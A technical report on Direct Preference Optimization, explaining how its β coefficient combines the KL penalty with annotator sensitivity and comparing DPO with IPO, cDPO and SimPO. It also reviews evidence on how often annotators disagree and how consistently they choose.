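# Fixed and Varying Preference Sensitivity in Direct Preference Optimization

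## From pairwise comparisons to the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model so that its responses match what people prefer. The training data are comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, using a loss with one adjustable number, β.

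Some comparisons are much easier to call than others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The user preferred the second, and nearly anyone who knows the answer would do the same. Now take a prompt from Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*: should companies be allowed to use AI to screen job applicants? One response stresses efficiency and the other fairness. (The authors use it to illustrate people who agree on the better response but differ in how strongly they prefer it. It could just as easily split people outright.)

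A dataset stores both comparisons in the same form, as a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and DPO applies the same β to both. Imai and colleagues interpret this as treating every annotation as equally decisive, while He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, interpret it as treating all pairs as equally informative. To judge either interpretation, we need to know where β comes from, which takes a little choice theory and some algebra.

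### A noisy choice between two rewards

The starting point is the random utility model. Each response y to a prompt x has a latent reward r(x, y), a number nobody observes. The annotator perceives each reward with some random noise added, and picks whichever total is higher. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two rewards, e₁ and e₂ for the noise, and Δr = r₁ − r₂ for the reward gap. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = P(r₁ + e₁ > r₂ + e₂) = P(e₂ − e₁ < Δr).

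So the choice probability depends only on the reward gap and on how the noise difference is distributed. If that difference follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(Δr), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The curve σ is its link function, which turns a reward gap into a probability. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one way to derive the model, which is to add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) to each response's reward, with the same scale for both. Gaussian noise leads instead to Thurstone's 1927 model, whose curve has a similar S shape. In ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalls drawing on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to develop a practical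 tool for predicting choices, now called the multinomial logit model.

Sun and colleagues attribute the noise to differences between annotators. Each annotator has fixed biases and always decides a given comparison the same way, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. They add that the same formula follows if the choice itself is random. A probability of 0.73 could therefore mean that 73% of people always prefer one response, or that everyone picks it 73% of the time.

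Now let the noise have scale q instead of 1. The probability becomes σ(Δr/q), or σ(λΔr) with λ = 1/q. This λ is the annotator's sensitivity, and some authors call it rationality or inverse temperature. For a pair with a reward gap of exactly 1:

| Sensitivity λ | Noise scale q | Probability of choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | σ(1) ≈ 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | σ(2) ≈ 0.88 |

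As λ approaches zero, the choice becomes a coin flip, and as λ grows without limit, the annotator always picks the better response. Only the product λΔr enters the formula, so an annotator with λ = 1 facing a gap of 2 chooses the better response with probability 0.88, as does an annotator with λ = 2 facing a gap of 1. Bierlaire explains in *Choice with multiple alternatives* that choice data do not separately identify the scale in logit models, so analysts usually set it to 1. He also warns that a parameter the data cannot identify still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model to a specific case. The plain Bradley–Terry model also sets λ = 1.

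### Four meanings of a strong preference

Writers on this subject use "strong preference" to mean several things, including a large reward gap and high sensitivity. The reward gap is a property of the pair of responses. It is large for the two answers about South Africa's president, and would be small if both named Ramaphosa in slightly different words. Sensitivity, λ, depends on the person choosing or the conditions they work in. If an annotator who checks facts and another hurrying through the last batch of the day both compared the South African answers, the reward gap would be the same, but λ might be 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

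Decisiveness is how far the choice probability lies from one half, and it depends on both the reward gap and the annotators' sensitivity. Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. Two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time when DPO was compared with a strong RLHF baseline, and 87% of the time when that baseline was compared with a much weaker setting of itself. If a population picks one response with probability p, two people drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Assuming p is the same for every pair within a comparison, the two agreement rates correspond to p ≈ 0.77 and p ≈ 0.93. Choices in the second comparison were more decisive, probably because the summaries had changed and the reward gap was larger, but the agreement rates alone cannot rule out more sensitive annotators.

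From here on, preference strength means how much better a person or a judge *reports* one response to be than another, such as "slightly better" or "much better" on a three-point scale. He and colleagues collect such reports from large language models, which rate the size of the difference between two responses from 0 to 1 and give a separate rating for confidence. A judge might rate the South African pair 0.9, but we still wouldn't know from that rating how often a hurried annotator picks the right answer. Imai and colleagues use "preference strength" for the quantity called sensitivity here.

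Standard DPO pools annotators' comparisons, which means it fits one model to all of them without recording who made each one. Suppose that, for the job-screening prompt, half the annotators always choose the efficiency response and half always choose the fairness response. The pooled choice probability is then one half, even though each annotator is completely decisive.

### The objective behind DPO

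DPO starts from the goal that RLHF pursues in its second stage. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model being trained gives response y to prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability under a reference model, usually the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt, the aim is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe what happens without it: the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response. Liu and colleagues add a practical worry, that a model free to drift will exploit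 the mistakes of an imperfect reward model.

This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β · E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)))].

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all possible responses Z(x), and divide by it:

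π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π = π⋆. So the optimum is π⋆, which is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Conventional RLHF avoids computing it by sampling responses and improving the model gradually, usually with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm.

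### Where the constant cancels and β enters

Rafailov and colleagues used the solution in reverse. Instead of asking which model is best for a given reward, they asked which reward would make a given model the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward constant is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. Both belong to the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes β log Z(x):

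r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β [log(π⋆(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π⋆(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

The bracket is the log-ratio margin, h. It measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. The equation then reads Δr = βh. The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except the reward gap, so the probability of the recorded choice is σ(βh). The last step replaces the ideal π⋆ with the model in training and maximises the likelihood of the choices in the dataset, which amounts to minimising

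L = −average of log σ(βh) over all pairs.

In this DPO loss, β multiplies the margin inside the link function, although it entered the derivation as the weight on the KL penalty. The derivation also used σ(Δr), which sets every annotator's sensitivity to 1. With σ(λΔr) instead, the coefficient of h would be λβ, so the single coefficient in the loss must represent both the KL weight and the annotators' sensitivity.

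Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35. Training starts from the reference model, so h = 0, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, both responses have a log-probability of −38. The chosen one has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so h = 5. With β = 0.1, the predicted probability is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. With β = 0.5, the same h gives a probability of σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Their code takes β as a single number for the whole dataset.

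A model trained with a shared β can still predict different probabilities for different pairs. With β = 0.1, it could have h = 30 on the South African comparison and h = 0 on the job-screening one, giving predicted probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5. So "equally decisive" is too strong as a description of what DPO *can* represent. The shared β means that raising the margin h by one unit always adds β to the log-odds of the choice, whoever made it and whatever the prompt.

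### Notation and measures

Papers in this area use a few of the same letters for different things. The table gives the meanings used in this report and the conflicts most likely to mislead readers of the original papers.

| Symbol | Meaning here | Conflicting usage |
|---|---|---|
| β | Coefficient on the margin in the DPO loss | Imai and colleagues: sensitivity. Liu and colleagues: also annotator rationality, with τ for the KL weight. Bierlaire: weights on the features of an option |
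| λ | Sensitivity | Imai and colleagues: a parameter of the Gamma distribution. He and colleagues: settings of the training process. Raheja and Pochhi: the weight on one term of a different loss |
| q | Noise scale, 1/λ | Sun and colleagues: written b |
| Δr | Gap in latent reward | Imai and colleagues: the log-ratio margin, without β |
| h | Log-ratio margin, without β | He and colleagues: written Δr with a hat |
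| x, y | Prompt and response | Bierlaire: x is a feature of an option |

Three measures recur in the experiments. The win rate is the fraction of prompts on which a judge, usually a strong language model such as GPT-4, prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the responses were as long as the baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) introduced it for the AlpacaEval benchmark. The mean log-ratio margin is the average of h over comparisons held out from training.

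The length correction exists because judge models tend to favour longer answers. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that it raises the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction is still an estimate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that it needs both short and long responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length instructions given to one model moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. A gap of a few points between two training methods could therefore still be partly due to length.

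Margins can also be hard to compare. Imai and colleagues report a "preference margin", which they describe as the difference in log-probability between the two responses, computed directly from the trained model. In the worked example above, that difference is 0, while h is 5. The h needed to predict a choice with a given probability also depends on β. For a probability of 0.73, h must be 10 when β is 0.1 but only 2 when β is 0.5, so a larger mean margin doesn't necessarily mean a better fit to what people chose.

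## The two jobs of the coefficient β

β weights the KL penalty, so each unit of KL divergence from the reference model offsets β units of reward. β also multiplies h in the DPO loss, where it is the slope of the assumed choice curve. The penalty weight and the slope are equal only when the annotators' sensitivity is 1.

### Matching β to a penalty

Let b be the KL penalty a developer intends, and keep β for the number that goes into the DPO loss. The best model under penalty b satisfies Δr = bh for every pair. Annotators with sensitivity λ therefore choose the first response with probability

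σ(λΔr) = σ(λbh).

DPO fits the curve σ(βh) to these same choices, and the two curves coincide when

β = λb.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) derives the same identity in terms of the noise scale q, with β equal to the KL penalty divided by q. Running DPO with coefficient β therefore gives the model that is optimal for a KL penalty of β/λ. This assumes that all annotators share one λ, that the logistic curve is correct, and that the model has enough data and flexibility to fit the choice probabilities.

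Suppose the intended penalty is 0.1 and a pair has a reward gap of 1, so the intended margin is 10. Annotators with λ = 2 pick the better response 88% of the time. If the developer sets β = 0.1, DPO fits the margin h that satisfies σ(0.1h) = 0.88, which is 20. This is twice the intended margin, as if the penalty were 0.05. Annotators with λ = 0.5 pick the better response 62% of the time, and the fitted margin is 5, as if the penalty were 0.2. To get the intended margin, the developer would need β = 0.2 when λ = 2 and β = 0.05 when λ = 0.5.

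When everyone has the same sensitivity, this hardly matters in practice. Developers usually try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best model, which accounts for λ even if they don't know its value. But a single β can't account for a λ that differs between prompts or people.

The comparisons are little help in choosing β. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof that β log(π/π_ref) can represent essentially any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, so a fully flexible model can fit the choices equally well with any β. Halving β doubles every log-ratio margin, which moves the model further from the reference without changing the fit. Developers therefore have to judge β by something else, such as win rates.

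### Is a larger β conservative or strong?

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes low values of β as aggressive and high values as conservative. The description by He and colleagues is almost the opposite. They say that a larger β enforces "stronger updates" and a smaller one gives "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution".

Some of the confusion in this literature is only about notation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) divides the KL penalty by β, so a larger β there means a *weaker* penalty and a model that moves further from its starting point. Wu and He use the same loss, so notation can't explain their disagreement. Their descriptions fit different stages of training.

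The derivative of the loss on one recorded choice with respect to the margin h is −βσ(−βh), so training increases h with a strength of βσ(−βh). At the start of training, h = 0 and σ(0) = ½, so the first step scales with β/2. He et al. split βσ(−βh) into a scale, β, and a saturation term, σ(−βh), which shrinks as the model gets the pair right. A larger β increases the scale but also makes saturation set in at a smaller margin.

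Now consider where training ends. Suppose many annotators have judged one pair and a fraction p chose the first response. The average loss is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh).

Its derivative is β(σ(βh) − p), which is zero when σ(βh) = p. Solving for h gives logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.75 the logit is about 1.10, which gives these values:

| β | First-step factor for one recorded choice (β/2) | Final margin (logit(0.75)/β) |
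|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | about 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | about 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 2.2 |

(A quarter of the choices push the other way, so the average push at the first step is β/4. The proportions between the rows stay the same.)

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the first step ten times larger and the final margin ten times smaller. He and colleagues are therefore right about the early updates, and Wu and colleagues about the final margin. A smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference if training stops early, but lets it move further away with enough training.

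### Pairs with a single label

The final margins in the table need many labels for the same pair. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair. With one label, the observed frequency of the recorded choice is 1, and logit(1) is infinite. For every positive β, the loss on that pair, log(1 + e^(−βh)), keeps falling as h grows and never reaches a minimum.

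Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the problem can occur even when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The model that best fits those three labels gives the other response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty was meant to be.

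Fisch and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. The log-ratio margin of every pair then goes to infinity at the optimum, for any β. They write that β can limit how fast this happens but "cannot alter the final destination". The optimal model may not even favour the chosen responses. The loss reaches its lower limit whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones have any positive probability, so almost all of the probability can go to responses that nobody judged.

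A real language model shares its parameters across prompts, so the proof describes a worst case. If two nearly identical comparisons have opposite labels, what the model learns from one affects the other, and early in training it will tend towards a compromise like logit(p)/β. A large model that sees the data many times may still learn each label separately. *VPO* (2024) links the resulting growth in implicit rewards to DPO's instability over several passes through the data and to its need for early stopping. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the loss offers little protection because DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, whereas PPO applies an explicit penalty throughout training. When the optimum is at infinity, DPO does not enforce the constraint at any finite point.

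A small calculation shows what β does in this case. Take one pair with one label, ignore everything else in the dataset, and suppose that each training step raises h by exactly βσ(−βh). The margin then grows as follows:

| Training steps | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 38 | 33 | 13 |

After 30 steps, the largest β has moved the model furthest. After 300 steps the middle value is ahead, and after 3,000 steps the order is the reverse of what it was at 30. All of these margins would keep growing with more training, so none is an optimum. The stopping time matters as much as β, and the effect of β depends on it.

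### β and the learning rate

Kruzhilov found the same pattern in a real model, the small open Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, with the same learning rate in every run and β ranging from 0.0005 to 0.01. The initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% across that range, as the β/2 factor predicts. The model trained with the smallest β barely moved, while the final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, so the divergence did not fall steadily as β rose.

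To explain this, Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops once the push on a pair falls below some tolerance c, which stands for gradient noise, a shrinking learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting βσ(−βh) = c and solving for the margin gives

h = (1/β) · log(β/c − 1), for β > 2c.

If β is below 2c, even the first push is too weak to move the model from the reference. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6c and shrinks beyond that. A denser set of runs gave c ≈ 0.0006, so the peak was at β ≈ 0.0028. The common default of 0.1 is far above that peak, in the region where a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

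The peak's location depends on the training setup, so 0.0028 is not a general threshold. Many developers use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient size, which cancels much of any factor that multiplies every gradient equally. Kruzhilov still saw very small values of β stall training under AdamW, but only at smaller values than under SGD.

Other measurements support the conservative reading at ordinary settings. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained models with several values of β and found that larger values reduced the KL divergence from the reference on held-out chosen responses. With a Mistral-7B base model, a smaller β gave higher length-controlled win rates despite the larger divergence, which they suggest may be because the reference model was weak. Values as large as 10 worked better in some other settings.

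This also makes loss curves hard to compare. The DPO loss depends only on the product βh, so a margin of 20 with β = 0.05 and a margin of 2 with β = 0.5 both give a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov reports runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL divergences differ several-fold.

Kruzhilov's remedy is a rescaled loss with the same optimum as DPO, in which β no longer multiplies the update. Dividing the DPO loss by β illustrates the idea. The push becomes σ(−βh), which is ½ at the first step for every β, so β controls how quickly the push shrinks as h grows, while the learning rate sets the step size. Developers can get part of this benefit from ordinary DPO by retuning the learning rate whenever they change β. If they don't, comparing several β values also compares several step sizes, and a badly chosen learning rate can make a fixed β look worse than it is.

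### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues respond to the single-label problem by changing the objective. They show that, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds that people prefer the model's response, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so for a unanimous preference the reward term can outweigh any penalty. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) instead maximises the probability that people prefer the response. This keeps the reward term at or below 1, so the penalty can always balance it.

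With τ as the KL penalty, the IPO loss on one recorded choice is

(h − 1/(2τ))².

The target of 1/(2τ) comes from using each comparison in both orders. The target margin is 1/τ when the chosen response comes first and 0 when the rejected response comes first. The average of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these targets. With τ = 0.1, the combined target is 5, and the loss pulls h back down if it rises above 5, which DPO's loss never does for a pair with a single label.

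Azar and colleagues give an example with two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, where everyone prefers the first. DPO gives the first response a probability of 1, however strong the penalty. IPO gives it a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1. They also trained small models on three responses, with one observed comparison for each pair. At every penalty they tried, DPO put all its probability on the response that won both of its comparisons, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was large.

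In IPO, τ is therefore the weight of a penalty that still limits how far the model moves from the reference model when each pair has one label. IPO has no link function, so τ isn't the slope of a choice curve. The effect of τ on the first step depends on how the loss is written. In the form above, the first-step factor is 1/τ, so a larger τ makes both the first step and the final margin smaller. The algorithm in Azar et al. multiplies the loss by τ, which makes the first-step factor 1 for every τ.

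IPO makes no assumption about annotators' sensitivity, but it doesn't correct for differences in it either. If a fraction p of many annotators choose the first response, the fitted margin for an isolated pair is (2p − 1)/(2τ). With a reward gap of 1 and τ = 0.1, the margin is about 3.8 for annotators with λ = 2 and about 1.2 for annotators with λ = 0.5. The model therefore learns a margin about three times as large from the more sensitive annotators, even though the reward gap is the same. With DPO at β = 0.1 the margins were 20 and 5, so IPO narrows the difference without removing it. When each pair has only one label, IPO gives the question about South Africa's president and the one about screening job applicants the same target.

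*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a drawback of a constant target. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35. With τ = 0.2, the IPO target is 2.5. A model that meets this target exactly has zero loss but still assigns the rejected response a higher probability.

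IPO and DPO share another limitation. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, they control the ratio between the responses but not how far each one's probability moves from the reference. If both log-probabilities in that example fell to −60, the margin would be 5. IPO with τ = 0.1 would then have zero loss, even though the chosen response had become e²⁰ times less likely.

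IPO's finite target hasn't made it better than DPO in practice, at least in the experiments by Meng and colleagues. They tuned each method separately and tested two model families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. IPO's length-controlled win rate was 3 to 7 percentage points lower than DPO's in all four settings. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, IPO did better than DPO in one of the four settings. Perhaps ordinary training runs stop before DPO's lack of a finite optimum does much harm, though the experiments weren't designed to test that.

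Conservative DPO (cDPO), a smaller change to DPO that Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, also gives a finite target. It assumes that a fixed share ε of the labels are wrong, so the final margin for a pair with one label is logit(1 − ε)/β, or about 22 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. cDPO keeps β as the slope of a logistic curve and assumes the same error rate for every annotator and pair.

### SimPO and a slope without a price

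SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let m be the average for the chosen response minus the average for the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(βm − γ),

where γ is an offset, so the scaled difference βm has to exceed γ before the predicted probability passes one half. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

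These values of β are much larger than DPO's 0.1, but they multiply the average log-probability per token rather than the total. If both responses have 200 tokens, a β of 2 on the average is equivalent to 0.01 on the total.

In SimPO, β has only one of the two jobs, setting the slope of the assumed choice curve. The objective has no KL term, so β has no penalty b to match. Even so, Meng and colleagues found that raising β reduced the KL divergence from the starting model, as it did for DPO. The slope alone can explain this, because a steeper curve saturates at a smaller difference. They attribute SimPO's limited drift overall to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large language models. A pair with one label still has no finite optimum under SimPO, because the offset shifts the curve sideways but does not limit m.

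SimPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four settings tested, but judging by the ablations, the gain seems to come from parts of the method other than β. In the Mistral-7B base setting, SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. Removing the offset lowered SimPO's score to 16.8%, and removing the averaging over tokens lowered it to 11.9%.

SimPO also assumes uniform sensitivity, since β and γ are the same for every comparison. Because it averages over tokens, the slope does vary with response length if the margin is measured in total log-probability. For two responses of equal length, the slope is β divided by that length, so it is half as steep at 400 tokens as at 200. This variation depends only on length, so if a careful annotator and a hurried one make the same choice between the same two responses, their labels have the same effect on training.

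## What comparison data reveal about annotators' sensitivity

A shared β does little harm if every prompt and every annotator has about the same sensitivity. Decisiveness varies, since people agree almost unanimously on some comparisons and split evenly on others. But decisiveness depends on both the reward gap and sensitivity, and it is hard to tell from the choices alone which of the two is varying.

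### How often annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them reported a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the other.

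The authors then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes, and these were the main ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
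| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Most of the other causes concerned refusals. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long.

Most disagreement seems to come from taste or from different readings of the prompt. These pairs resemble the job-screening comparison, where the pooled choice probability is near one half even if each annotator is quite sure. Errors are the cause that looks most like low sensitivity, because an annotator can miss an error. However, these causes are the researchers' interpretations. Nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again, so some of the apparent differences in taste could come from people who would have chosen differently the next day.

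Annotators' votes are a better measure of their disagreement than a trained reward model. Zhang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to these datasets and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs with high agreement. The same was true of models trained on every annotator's label rather than only the majority choice.

Splitting people into demographic groups doesn't remove the disagreement either. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Raters of the same response gave different scores in 85% of cases. For toxicity, agreement within each gender, ethnic or political group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level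 agreement. The 85% is not comparable with the figures for diverging pairs, because people rated single responses and a one-point difference counted as disagreement.

### Strength and agreement in HelpSteer3

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer a response. If strong preferences are more decisive, other people should agree with them more often. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. HelpSteer3 annotators say whether one response is slightly better, better or much better than the other, and these ratings count as strengths of 1, 2 and 3.

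Their audit leaves out one annotator at a time. For each pair, it sets one vote aside and checks whether the remaining annotators all chose the same response. If they didn't, it discards that observation. If they did, it averages their reported strengths and records whether the held-out annotator chose the same response. It then repeats this for the other annotators. One part of the dataset gave 7,165 usable votes:

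| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.98 to 4.32. In a larger part of the data, the difference was 4.2 points.

These agreement rates are much higher than those in a typical set of comparisons, partly because the audit counts only cases where the other annotators agreed with each other. If two people prefer response A and one prefers B, holding out either A vote leaves a split, so the audit discards those two observations and counts only the held-out B vote. A contested pair therefore contributes one observation, while a unanimous pair contributes three. Assuming three votes per pair, the totals imply that 118 of the 2,467 usable pairs, or about 5%, were contested.

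The more serious problem is how HelpSteer3 was built. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five votes per pair, kept the three closest together, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. The scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, so "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" are exactly 2 points apart, and any stronger disagreement about which response is better exceeds the limit. The three votes kept for a pair can therefore favor different responses only if all three annotators chose "slightly", which puts every remaining disagreement in the bottom strength group. The filter produces both the 100% rates and the direction of the difference.

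Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% rates don't mean universal agreement in HelpSteer3, but they cite the restriction in their own design as the reason and don't mention the filter. The audit would be far more informative if it were run on the votes that Wang and colleagues removed.

HelpSteer2 gives some idea of how much filtering can affect measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of 0.878 for its filtered preference labels. Zhang and colleagues restored the votes left out of the public release and got 0.389. Some of the difference may come from the question annotators were asked, because Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from separate helpfulness scores.

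### When one person chooses twice

In Sun and colleagues' account, each annotator always decides a given comparison the same way, and the randomness comes from which annotator receives it. Testing this requires the same person to judge the same pair more than once, but preference datasets rarely include such repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has a small set. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. The researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers:

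| First judgment | Chose the same response again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

A repeat rate of 68% means that a person picks one of the two responses with probability 0.8 on each occasion, according to the formula used earlier for agreement between two people and assuming that this probability is the same for every pair. This is well below the probability of 1 that a fixed choice would have.

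The figure probably overstates the randomness somewhat, because participants could answer "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to a tie counted as not repeating the choice. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be chance. Still, the results suggest that a good part of the noise in preference data comes from individual people answering inconsistently.

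Annotators may be more consistent in other judgments. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high consistency when annotators rated the similarity of two responses and later rated the same pair in reverse order. But rating similarity is a different task from choosing between responses, and may be easier to repeat consistently.

### A large gap or little noise

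Repeating a comparison can show how decisive one person is, but not whether this comes from a large reward difference Δr or a small noise scale q, because choice probabilities depend only on the ratio Δr/q. For example, multiplying every reward for a prompt and its q by 3 leaves every choice probability unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues point out that the same is true for any positive factor, and that the factor can differ between prompts.

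Suppose 95% of people choose the answer that names Ramaphosa, so the log-odds are about 3. The reward gap could be 3 with a noise scale of 1. It could also be 1 with a noise scale of one third, because the answer is easy to check and few people make mistakes. Collecting a million more labels would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help us tell which explanation is correct.

The ideal trained model depends on which explanation is correct. With an intended KL penalty of 0.1, the ideal margin h is 30 under the first explanation and 10 under the second, but DPO with β = 0.1 fits a margin of 30 in both cases.

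More responses to the same prompt don't reveal the noise scale on their own. If the log-odds are 2 between responses A and B and 1 between B and C, and the noise scale is the same for both comparisons, then the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. But both gaps could be large with a lot of noise or small with a little. The data determine the order of the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps, which is enough to rank the responses but not to set margins across prompts.

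### When known offsets fix the scale

To separate q from the rewards, we need something whose size in reward units we already know. Khorasani and colleagues consider an offset d, which their training method sets according to the reported strength of a preference. For a comparison between A and B, they define the score

s_AB = (Δr_AB − d_AB)/q.

Suppose we know all the scores and offsets for a prompt, and that all its comparisons share the same q. If d = 0, doubling the rewards and q leaves the scores unchanged, as before. If d is nonzero, doubling them changes the scores because d stays fixed, but a different change in the rewards might still compensate for a change in q. For example, if d = 1 and the score is 1, the reward gap could be 2 with q = 1, or 3 with q = 2, so one comparison between two different responses is never enough to determine q.

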